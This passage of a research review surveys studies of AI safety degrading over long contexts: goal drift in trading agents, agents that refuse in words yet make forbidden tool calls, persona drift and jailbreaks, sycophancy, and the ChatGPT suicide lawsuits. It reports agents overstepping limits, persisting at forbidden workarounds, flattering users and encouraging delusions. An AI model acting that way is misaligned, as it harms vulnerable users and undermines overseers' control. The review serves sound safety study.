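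News articles and emails from clients and staff pushed the agent toward the other goal but never ordered it to switch. After the agent gave in, it received articles praising the new direction. Appeals to helpfulness, such as an argument that higher profits would help pension funds, worked better than blunt demands.

The drift score compares a run under pressure with a baseline run. If the agent invests 80% of its available budget in line with its goal in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The maximum score is 1.

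The runs with pressure alone lasted 30 steps. In other runs, the agent spent up to 64 steps (over 90,000 tokens) pursuing the opposite goal as a temporary means to its main one, then had 10 steps to return to the main goal. An additional score for these runs measured the agent's failure to sell the stocks it had bought in the temporary phase.

| Model | Drift score after 30 steps of pressure, profit goal, plain prompt | Behavior after a temporary goal, emphatic prompt |
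|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Over 0.9 | No drift in purchases in 240 runs, slight failure to sell |
| GPT-4o | Over 0.9 | Substantial drift |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5 to 0.6 | Almost no drift in purchases without added pressure, but a growing failure to sell |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.5 to 0.6 | Substantial drift after only 16 temporary steps |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the worst in one test and the best in the other. The prompts explain much of this. The plain prompt only stated the goal, while the emphatic one called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and instructed it to ignore emissions completely. Under pressure alone, the emphatic prompt nearly eliminated drift. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of a vague instruction, since a real portfolio manager would probably take clients' letters into account. The models may also favor low emissions, since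 scores under the plain prompt were only 0.25 to 0.37 when reducing emissions was the assigned goal.

The emphatic prompt was no longer enough for most models after they had pursued a temporary goal. An agent under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating what it did last quarter, but an agent returning from a temporary goal has to do the opposite of what it has done up to 64 times.

### Distance from the instruction or imitation

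A longer temporary phase puts more tokens between the system prompt and the later decisions, and it also adds more examples of the agent pursuing the other goal. Arike and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by replacing the whole phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than in the original runs and rose only slightly with length, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell.

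Distance alone therefore explains little of the drift, although a repeated token may be unusually easy to ignore. Gamage found that text resembling the task weakened formatting rules more than neutral text did, so fifty quarters of market news might draw attention away from the system prompt even if a repeated token doesn't.

To test for imitation, the researchers kept the user's messages from the temporary phase but replaced all the agent's replies with a sentence of random strings. An agent that copied these replies would write nonsense, make no trades and get the maximum drift score. Scores rose with the number of nonsense replies and tended to be higher for the models that had drifted most in the original runs, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence "only suggestive". A model that copies gibberish has also stopped working,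 which is different from adopting a rival goal.

In another experiment, models continued each other's runs. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it took over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet than when it continued its own run. Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks after its own temporary phases, but it bought some after GPT-4o mini's. Most of the individual differences were again not statistically significant, but later work found larger effects of this kind.

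### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' goal was to maximize profits, and the prompt was more explicit than the earlier emphatic one. Every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at or near zero drift through 30 steps of pressure.

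The researchers then let GPT-4o mini manage the portfolio for 30 steps, in which it drifted, and handed the run to a newer model for 10 more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. When the inherited history included 32 steps of a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

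Much of the remaining drift in that harder test came from models failing to undo earlier decisions. They put new money into the right stocks but kept the stocks they already held, despite instructions to use the whole budget. This is less alarming than adopting the wrong goal, but an agent that leaves its predecessor's mistakes in place can still do damage.

All the takeovers in the 30-step test came from one GPT-4o mini run, so another run might have produced more or less drift. The effect was also weaker in a second setting, a simulated emergency room where the agent ordered a queue of patients. Most models recovered there, and only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably after a takeover under pressure. Menon and colleagues suspect this is because ordering a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the prompts also told models to rank insured patients first regardless of need, so the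 models' own values may have affected the results.

In a further test, each model built up its own history by pursuing profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the system prompt to call for lower emissions, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while Sonnet with thinking usually switched. This is fairly direct evidence that a model's earlier actions can outweigh its current instructions, although a model might also treat a long, consistent record as evidence of what its employer wants.

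An agent's log may contain actions from several models. *History Anchors* (2026) notes that an unsafe action in the log could come from a faulty planning program, a model with weaker safety training, or an attacker who forged part of the conversation. A well-trained model can therefore start a task with unsafe actions in its history that it did not take.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

The attempted deletion described above came from a small study that tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, in four scenarios of at most 10 turns each. In two scenarios, the user gave a sympathetic reason for wrongdoing: moving a patient up a waiting list to save a child, and inflating profits to save a company from bankruptcy. The third scenario was the deletion, and the fourth was a harmless calculation.

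Yu and colleagues report that six of the seven models refused the deletion task in words, but four of those six (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5) used tools on it anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3 refused and took no action. Mistral-7B didn't refuse, but it took no action either.

These figures come from one run per model, so they can't show how often each model behaves this way. Any tool call counted as a violation, so an agent that only opened the file got the same score as one that tried to delete the record. The text score covered the plan and the final answer together, so it doesn't show whether the refusal came before the action. The run continued after a refusal, so the agent had more turns in which to act.

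Some of the agents may have been stuck in a loop. GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 each made the same tool call at least three times in a row on the deletion task. In one run of the harmless task, an agent calculated the correct average and then recalculated it until it reached the turn limit. Repeating a successful call also looks like self-conditioning, but it has little to do with safety training.

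Larger studies confirm that what models say and what they do can differ, but not that one gradually turns into the other. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) collected 17,420 runs from six models, mostly on requests for actions that regulations or company policies forbid. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.2 both refused in words and made a forbidden tool call in 21% of the runs with forbidden requests. The other five models did so in 2% to 8%. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals accompanied a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

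However, Cartagena and Teixeira scored the refusal in the final reply, after the tool calls had finished. An agent that opened a confidential file, recognized the problem and then refused to go further would count as having a gap. Hadeliya and colleagues found similar delayed refusals in padded tasks. The gap shows that a written refusal is poor evidence that the agent hadn't already acted, but acting and then refusing is the reverse of refusing first and giving in later.

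The divergence also appears without any history. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models two matching versions of each harmful request, one with tools and one without, in separate conversations. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary version with tools. The wording differed slightly because the versions with tools named the tools to use. The context contained no earlier refusal or action that could have weakened the models' safety behavior, so they were less safe with tools from the first step.

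They also found that an internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented only some of the unsafe calls, mainly by making the model stop using tools. Training on written refusals can still reduce harmful actions. In a pilot with one training run per model, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that fine-tuning on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals reduced the rate of harmful tool calls by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B.

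### Bad examples and unrelated questions

Harmful examples can also affect a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and first observed it in models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behavior. Liu, Wang and colleagues (*Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, 2026) tested whether text in the context could have the same effect. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports, then asked it 64 other questions.

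The share of misaligned replies was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the advice appeared as an assistant's answers to users than when the same advice appeared as quoted documents, where the share stayed below 1%. The result held for a stricter set of 35 questions about subjects such as philosophy and creative writing, with 29% of replies misaligned after the financial examples and 31% after the sports ones.

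The model seems to have responded to a cue to continue the behavior, rather than to the harmful text itself. When the researchers presented the financial advice as a log of an assistant's past replies, 4% of the new replies were misaligned. Adding a request to continue in the same style raised the rate to 52%. With documents, the same request raised it from zero to 68%.

The experiment has limited implications for agents because a record of bad replies did little by itself to change the model's behavior on other subjects. Liu and colleagues also placed the advice in real conversation turns, and a human rater found no misaligned replies in a sample of cases where the user hadn't asked for the pattern to continue. An agent's software repeatedly prompts the model for the next step of the same task, which might act as a weaker cue to continue the pattern, but the study didn't test that. Several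 of the other models they tried, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, showed no difference between examples and documents.

Some agents also save records of completed tasks and consult them later. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) added records of successfully completed harmful tasks to the memory of agents built on Qwen3-32B. The agents became steadily less safe on new tasks as these records accumulated. Starting a new session would not help, because the agent would load the same records again.

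### Agents that kept their goal

Agents that kept to their goals usually had an explicit prompt. GPT-5-mini recovered from inherited drift when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal, but not when the prompt omitted this. For most other models, the clearer wording made little difference.

Reasoning before acting helped many models, though less reliably than in the arithmetic task. It let Claude Sonnet 4.5 notice a changed goal in its system prompt, but not recover fully from another agent's drift. Menon and colleagues also had the user directly contradict the system prompt, and the models that favored the system prompt were not consistently the steadiest. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini always followed the system prompt. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, but was among the models that drifted most. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user,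 yet it had switched goals without difficulty when the system prompt changed.

Imitation can also keep an agent following its goal. If its first twenty decisions follow the goal, it has twenty good examples to imitate. This may be why agents with a clear prompt resisted 30 steps of pressure so easily, and why GPT-4o mini behaved better after taking over from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Conditioning on its own history becomes dangerous when that history contains a lapse, or when the situation changes and the agent has to stop doing what it has done so far.

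### Erosion and persistence

An agent that keeps working meets more situations in which it might take an unwanted action, so it may do more harm over a longer run even if its history has no effect on it. This persistence differs from erosion, in which what is already in the agent's context makes it more likely to take an unwanted action in a given situation.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built for long tasks that often kept trying when it reached the limits of its restricted environment, where earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. This persistence can make a violation more likely even if the model's safety training doesn't weaken during the run. Suppose an agent has a 0.2% chance of finding and using a forbidden workaround each time it attempts a blocked task. Its overall chance of doing so is 0.6% if it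 gives up after 3 attempts and 45% if it makes 300, even though the chance per attempt stays the same.

The earlier models may have stopped because they ran out of ideas, or because nobody had trained them to continue after a setback, rather than because they were more disposed to respect the limits. Training for long tasks rewards agents that keep going, so the model gained this persistence from training.

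To distinguish the two, researchers could save a run at a late step and present the same situation many times, with the full history in half the trials and a short, neutral account of the facts in the rest. If the agent breaks the rule more often with the full history, the history has weakened its safety-trained behavior, and trimming or correcting that history should help. If the rates are the same, trimming will make no difference, and the developer has to limit the number of attempts or train the agent to stop and ask when it is blocked.

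## How a model's character drifts over a conversation

A chat model usually writes as a polite, cautious assistant, but it learned from text by and about many kinds of people, and it can imitate most of them. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and later training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant. Persona drift is movement away from that character during a conversation. If refusing harmful requests is a trait of the Assistant, a model that drifts into another character may stop refusing, even if its context contains no examples of compliance.

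A model can also drift in the opposite direction, by losing a role that its system prompt assigned. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work in which models stopped following such instructions and returned to their default behavior. The research below is about that default behavior.

### Finding the Assistant Axis

Activations are the numbers a network computes in each layer as it processes text. Each layer produces thousands of them for each token, and they can be treated as the coordinates of a point. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), a separate team from the one behind *LongSafety*, looked for a direction in the space of these points that separates the Assistant from other characters. They used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

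The researchers had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, for a total of 1,200 responses. They used another model to judge whether each response was in character and discarded those that weren't. They averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get one point per role. They also averaged the activations over 1,200 responses the model gave as itself. The Assistant Axis is this second average minus the average of the points for all the roles the model had fully adopted.

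The projection of a response on this axis measures how far its activations lie in the Assistant's direction. Suppose activations had only two numbers, with averages of (8, 3) for the default Assistant and (2, 3) for the roles. The difference is (6, 0), so the axis runs along the first number, and the second number doesn't affect the projection. A later response with activations (4, 7) has a projection of 4, which is closer to the roles' 2 than to the Assistant's 8.

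A separate analysis suggests that the axis doesn't result only from the subtraction. The researchers calculated the direction along which the roles differed most, without using the default responses. This direction was similar to the Assistant Axis in all three models, with evaluators and consultants toward one end and bards and ghosts toward the other. The default Assistant was almost at one end of the range.

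Moving the activations along the axis also changed what the models wrote. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the Assistant and told it to act as an economist, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Without the push, it said Alibaba had developed it. Pushing the models toward the Assistant made them less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign a harmful character. Without any push, those jailbreaks drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions asked without a jailbreak.

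### Four kinds of conversation

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had three larger models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play the user. The conversations were about coding, writing, the user's emotional problems, or the nature of AI. Each pairing of a user model with a tested model had 100 conversations of each kind, with up to 15 turns each, and the tested model had no system prompt. The researchers projected the activations of every response onto the axis and averaged the results at each turn.

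The models drifted slightly in the coding and writing conversations but stayed in the Assistant's range. They moved much further toward the other end in the therapy-like conversations and the philosophical ones about AI. This happened in all three models with all three simulated users.

All the conversations could run for the same number of turns, so turn count alone can't explain the difference between subjects. The model's responses were least Assistant-like after requests to reflect on its own workings, describe its experiences, write in a particular author's voice, or respond to a painful disclosure. It stayed close to the Assistant when asked for checklists, technical explanations, edits or practical advice.

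### Why a change of character permits harm

Lu and colleagues tested the link between drift and harmful answers in conversations of only two turns. In the first turn, the model adopted one of the 275 roles and answered one of 10 harmless questions. The second turn was a harmful question, such as a request for ransomware tactics. After each of the 2,750 first turns, they tried 440 harmful questions and calculated the share that drew harmful answers.

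The further the first response was from the Assistant, the higher this share tended to be, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model. The link is substantial, but position on the axis accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm (the squared correlation), so most of the variation has other causes.

Whether a model that has drifted gives harmful answers depends partly on the character it has adopted. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Harm very rarely followed responses close to the Assistant, while responses far from it were followed by harm only in some roles. Drift therefore removes a character that reliably refuses, and the model's behavior then depends on the character that replaces it. A model that has drifted into writing as a sentimental companion may still refuse to explain ransomware,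 but it might agree too readily with a user who wants to cut off their friends.

This experiment used explicit role instructions to change the models' character, so it doesn't show that gradual drift has the same effect. The evidence for that comes from a few conversations in which Qwen and Llama drifted away from the Assistant persona and began to encourage a simulated user's delusions or isolation.

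### The latest message and the earlier conversation

Drift could build up a little with every turn, or the model could be responding to the kind of message it has just received. Lu and colleagues used the text of the latest user message to predict both the model's position on the axis after that message and the change in position since its previous response. R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, was 0.53 to 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the change.

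A hypothetical conversation shows why these two figures matter. In one version, the model's position depends only on the latest message. In the other, each philosophical message moves the model 2 points further from the Assistant, and coding messages have no effect.

| Turn | User's message | Position if the latest message sets it | Position if the effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | 10 | 10 |
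| 2 | Philosophy | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | Philosophy | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | Philosophy | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | Coding | 10 | 4 |

If the latest message sets the model's position, a philosophical message always leaves the model at 2, but the change is −8 at turn 2 and zero at turns 3 and 4. The message therefore predicts the position better than the change, which is what the researchers found. If the effects add up instead, every philosophical message changes the position by −2, and the position afterwards could be 8, 6 or 4. The message would then predict the change better than the position.

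An R² of 0.10 for the change is about what one would expect if the model's position depends mostly on the latest message. If earlier messages had no effect and successive messages were unrelated, R² for the change would be half of R² for the position, or about 0.27 to 0.38. But people usually stay on a subject for several turns, so most messages resemble the one before and there is less change to predict.

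Length alone therefore seems to have little effect on the model's character, at least up to 15 turns. The subject of the conversation matters much more. Length still matters indirectly, because a longer conversation has more opportunities to reach a subject that draws the model away from the Assistant. Drift of this kind is closer to persistence than to erosion, so changing the subject should bring the model back.

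In one conversation, the drift reversed even as the context grew. The researchers told Qwen to act as a broker of illegal insider information, and its projection fell as it complied with unethical requests. When the user began asking for ordinary explanations, the projection rose back into the Assistant's range. Qwen then refused a request about getting a fake passport in half of the repeated trials, although it had consistently complied with the earlier harmful questions.

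However, the regression can't fully separate the latest message from the history. The researchers pooled all four kinds of conversation, so a message about panic attacks also indicates that the conversation is probably therapy-like. A user who writes "you're still hedging" must already have had several evasive answers. Messages like these would predict the model's position even if the earlier conversation had caused the drift. The prediction also leaves 23% to 47% of the variation unexplained, and history may account for some of it. A better test would give the model the same message after different histories.

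### The same question after a coding session

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organizations for character drift. They collected 57 real sessions, most of them between programmers and coding agents, and copied the context at various points. In each copy, they asked the model an unrelated question, such as what its favorite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and number of turns.

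Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer that denied having preferences got a high score, and one that just named a favorite got a low score. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average after the real session. On one long session, 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3. The question was the same in both conditions, so the earlier conversation affects the answer. Since the filler was as long as the session, length alone can't explain the gap.

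The gap also appeared early. The table shows how it developed over the first 1,500 steps for four Claude models. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2 to 0.5.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
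| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.6 changed somewhere between steps 5 and 25 and hardly changed after that. In Claude Sonnet 5, which was tested on the full set of 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterwards. Compaction made no reliable difference. Parts of the real session in shuffled order had about the same effect as the original, and so did a session from another project. The models seem to respond to the general character of agent work rather than to an accumulating history.

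Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models near the Assistant. This is compatible with Ding's result because Lu's team measured activations while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding's team interrupted the coding work with a personal question. Ding's result also has less to do with safety, since it is harmless for a model to name a favorite programming language.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which model scores the answers. For Sonnet 5, it ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 with judges from five model families, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. The ranking of models varied less between judges. In a later test with the original judge, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and close to zero for GPT-6, so newer models don't all drift less.

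Reminding the model, in about 78 tokens, that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences largely removed the gap, though this reminder comes close to supplying the desired answer. It raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91. An unrelated exchange of the same form raised the score to about 2, so part of the effect came from interrupting the session.

### Activation capping

Developers with access to a model's activations can limit drift without adding any text. Lu and colleagues set a floor for the projection on the Assistant Axis and raised any activations that fell below it. They called this activation capping:

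h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on v, and τ is the floor. If the projection is 2 and the floor is 5, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3 times v adds 3 units in the Assistant's direction, so the new projection is 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change. The operation changes h only along v, so it preserves most of what h encodes about the subject and wording of the text.

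The researchers had to cap several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80. With the best settings, harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall, and some rose slightly.

Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave a success rate of 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the settings by comparing many combinations on the same tests, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new ones. They set the floor at roughly the average projection of the model's ordinary responses as the Assistant, so capping also shifts many responses that haven't drifted.

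The jailbreaks were short, so the main results don't show how well capping works in a long conversation. To test this, the researchers replayed the conversations in which Qwen and Llama had encouraged delusions or isolation. With capping, the models gave more measured replies and suggested contact with other people. But the simulated users' messages were unchanged, so they still responded to the original, more agreeable replies. A real user might have pushed harder after a cautious answer, or changed the subject.

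Ding and colleagues tried a related intervention on Qwen 3 32B after a coding session, pushing its activations at one layer toward the Assistant until their projection onto the Assistant axis recovered. The model's answers to personal questions did not become more Assistant-like. Either the axis doesn't control that part of the model's behavior, or intervening at one layer was not enough, as Lu and colleagues had found with capping.

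No one appears to have published a replication of the activation measurements on a larger or closed model. Outside researchers can't do this for closed models because they can't see the activations. The three models in the original study either weren't trained to reason at length before answering or had that feature turned off. The broader survey by Ding and colleagues shows that outward behavior shifts in many commercial models, but it can't show whether the same internal direction is involved.

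### Attractor states

A conversation can drift a long way even if each reply depends mainly on the message just before it. Suppose two copies of a model are talking, and the warmth of each reply is 1 plus 0.8 times the warmth of the previous one. If the first message has warmth 0, the next three replies have warmth 1, 1.8 and 2.44. After 10 replies the warmth is about 4.5, and it settles at 5. A conversation that starts at 10 falls to the same level. Researchers call an endpoint like this an attractor state.

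When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other in 2025, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy slightly exaggerated the positive tone of the other's last message.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for less dramatic drift in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial subjects. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its style and meaning, then subtracted the average for its subject. Debates between copies of the same model began in similar places but ended in a region typical of that model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend.

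When two different models debated, their final responses were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The influence was often one-sided. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only 27%. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment more on the conversation itself, while GPT-4o mini and some Gemini and Qwen models made their partners more flattering. These percentages exclude movement in directions unrelated to the partner, which was considerable for most models.

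The debates did not generally make the models' opinions more extreme. Several models became more neutral whichever side they had to defend, and Grok 4.1 kept a strongly supportive position. A stable endpoint is not necessarily harmful, and the study didn't measure refusals.

Attractors could have inflated the drift that Lu and colleagues measured, because their simulated users were also models. If the simulated user and the tested model each exaggerated the tone of the other's messages, the conversation could have moved further than one with a human user, who would bring in new information or get bored. The results were similar with three different simulated users, so one model's habits are unlikely to explain the drift, but all three may escalate more than people do. Lu and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with people.

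### Flattery over a conversation

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't, might grow as the model learns more about the user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* with 38 students, who each used a chatbot for two weeks in a single continuous conversation. The conversations averaged 90 questions and about 34,000 tokens.

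The researchers then gave five models descriptions of 10 personal conflicts in which members of an online forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the writer had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversation as context, or with a short profile extracted from that conversation using a separate prompt.

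| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversation | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had much more effect than the whole conversation it came from. Length can't explain this, but the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and that instruction may have caused much of the increase. Length may matter more for Llama 4 Scout, which became 15 points more sycophantic after unrelated conversations with nothing about the user. But Scout also produced gibberish after 38% of the students' conversations and 55% of the unrelated ones. The researchers excluded those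 cases, but their frequency suggests that the model was already having trouble with inputs of this length.

The study compares a long conversation history with no history, so it can't show whether flattery increases turn by turn. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn conversations about medical questions. Models gave in to the user in 2% to 3% of the single-turn tests and 6% to 9% of the multi-turn ones. Repeated chances to give in could produce this difference even if the model's resistance never weakens. A model with a 2.5% chance of giving in on each turn has about a 7.3% chance of giving in at least once over three turns.

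Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Ko and Geiping cite, found stronger evidence that drift grows over a conversation. Models lost accuracy by agreeing with users, and the loss compounded over successive turns.

The tone of a conversation can greatly change how sycophantic a model is, even without added length. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with the user's opinion 93% of the time when the prompt presented the conversation as a casual chat with a friend. The rate was 5% with a neutral prompt and 2% when the prompt asked for an expert's honest assessment. A long, friendly conversation might gradually establish the same casual tone, and sycophancy would then grow with familiarity rather than with the number of tokens.

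Existing sycophancy tests aren't well suited to measuring drift over a conversation. According to *FIGS* (2026), many use a fixed script in which the user objects to every answer, and some count any change of answer as sycophancy, even when the user gave a good reason for it. *FIGS* instead uses a simulated user who adapts to the model's replies in a realistic conversation, and it scores unwarranted agreement separately from empathy. A model can then comfort a distressed user without getting a worse score, as long as it doesn't also endorse a false belief.

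## What long conversations do to safeguards in deployed chatbots

Outside researchers usually have to simulate long conversations, but a company that runs a chatbot can examine real ones. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

### OpenAI's statement

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about users in emotional distress, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis hotline at first, but many messages later it might give an answer that its training should have prevented.

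OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the problem exists, because the company has more data on ChatGPT conversations than anyone else and had little reason to admit a weakness that wasn't real. But OpenAI didn't say how long a conversation has to be before the failure happens, how often it happens or which models are affected, and it said almost nothing about the cause.

The example fits several explanations. The model may have drifted away from its usual character, as open models did in simulated therapy-like conversations. It may have given too little weight to what the user disclosed much earlier. Or the chance of a bad answer may have been small and constant each time the subject came up, which happened many times.

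ChatGPT also has safeguards outside the model. Classifiers block responses that go against its safety training, and the software suggests a break during very long sessions. OpenAI attributed the problem in long conversations to the model's training. Separately, it said the classifiers sometimes rate a response as less serious than it is and let it through. Classifiers reduce the number of harmful answers users see, but they don't remove the effect of length. If they block nine out of ten harmful answers at any length, and the model gives ten times as many late in a conversation, users will still see ten times as many as they did early on.

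Some failures can also happen at the start of a conversation. OpenAI gave the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and believes they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this as play and reinforce the belief by asking curious questions. A bad response to a delusion on turn 200 is therefore evidence of erosion only if the model would have done better on turn 1.

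### The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death

OpenAI published the statement on the day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They sued for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in them.

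OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that his misuse of the product caused or contributed to the harm, and that its terms forbid users to seek advice about self-harm. It also says that the complaint quotes his chats selectively, and that he told ChatGPT he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, years before he used the chatbot. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response "disturbing" and said that Raine had used ChatGPT the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

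Both sides accept that Raine discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, but they disagree about what part its answers played in his death. The chat logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check whether those answers got worse as the conversations grew. Even the full logs might not show whether length was the cause, because a user's messages also change over months of conversation.

On January 30, 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy in San Francisco ordered Raine's case coordinated with the other California lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT harmed users' mental health. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were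 about two dozen by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50.

In August, Judge Ethan P. Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused Raine's death. OpenAI also faces separate suits that eight state attorneys general announced in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

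### Later figures for long conversations

After the August statement, OpenAI updated GPT-5 and reported that the model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The share of acceptable responses rose from 77% to 91% when the topic was suicide, and from 50% to 97% when it was emotional dependence on the chatbot. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o.

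These are substantial improvements, but determining whether length still has an effect would require a figure for short conversations on the same subjects. If the model is 99% reliable in those and 95% reliable in long ones, failures are still five times as common in long conversations.

The meaning of the 95% figure also depends on whether it refers to single responses or whole conversations. If it refers to conversations, 1 in 20 contains a failure. If it refers to responses and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 sensitive responses has about a 64% chance of containing at least one failure (1 − 0.95^20).

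### How a safety summary carries a warning forward

If a long conversation has weakened a model's safeguards, starting a new one should restore them. But this also removes everything the user has disclosed, so a question that would worry anyone who had read the previous conversation can look innocent.

OpenAI addressed this problem in May 2026 with safety summaries (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about earlier statements that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. The system keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use such context, for example by calming the situation, leaving out dangerous details or suggesting a safer alternative. The work covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

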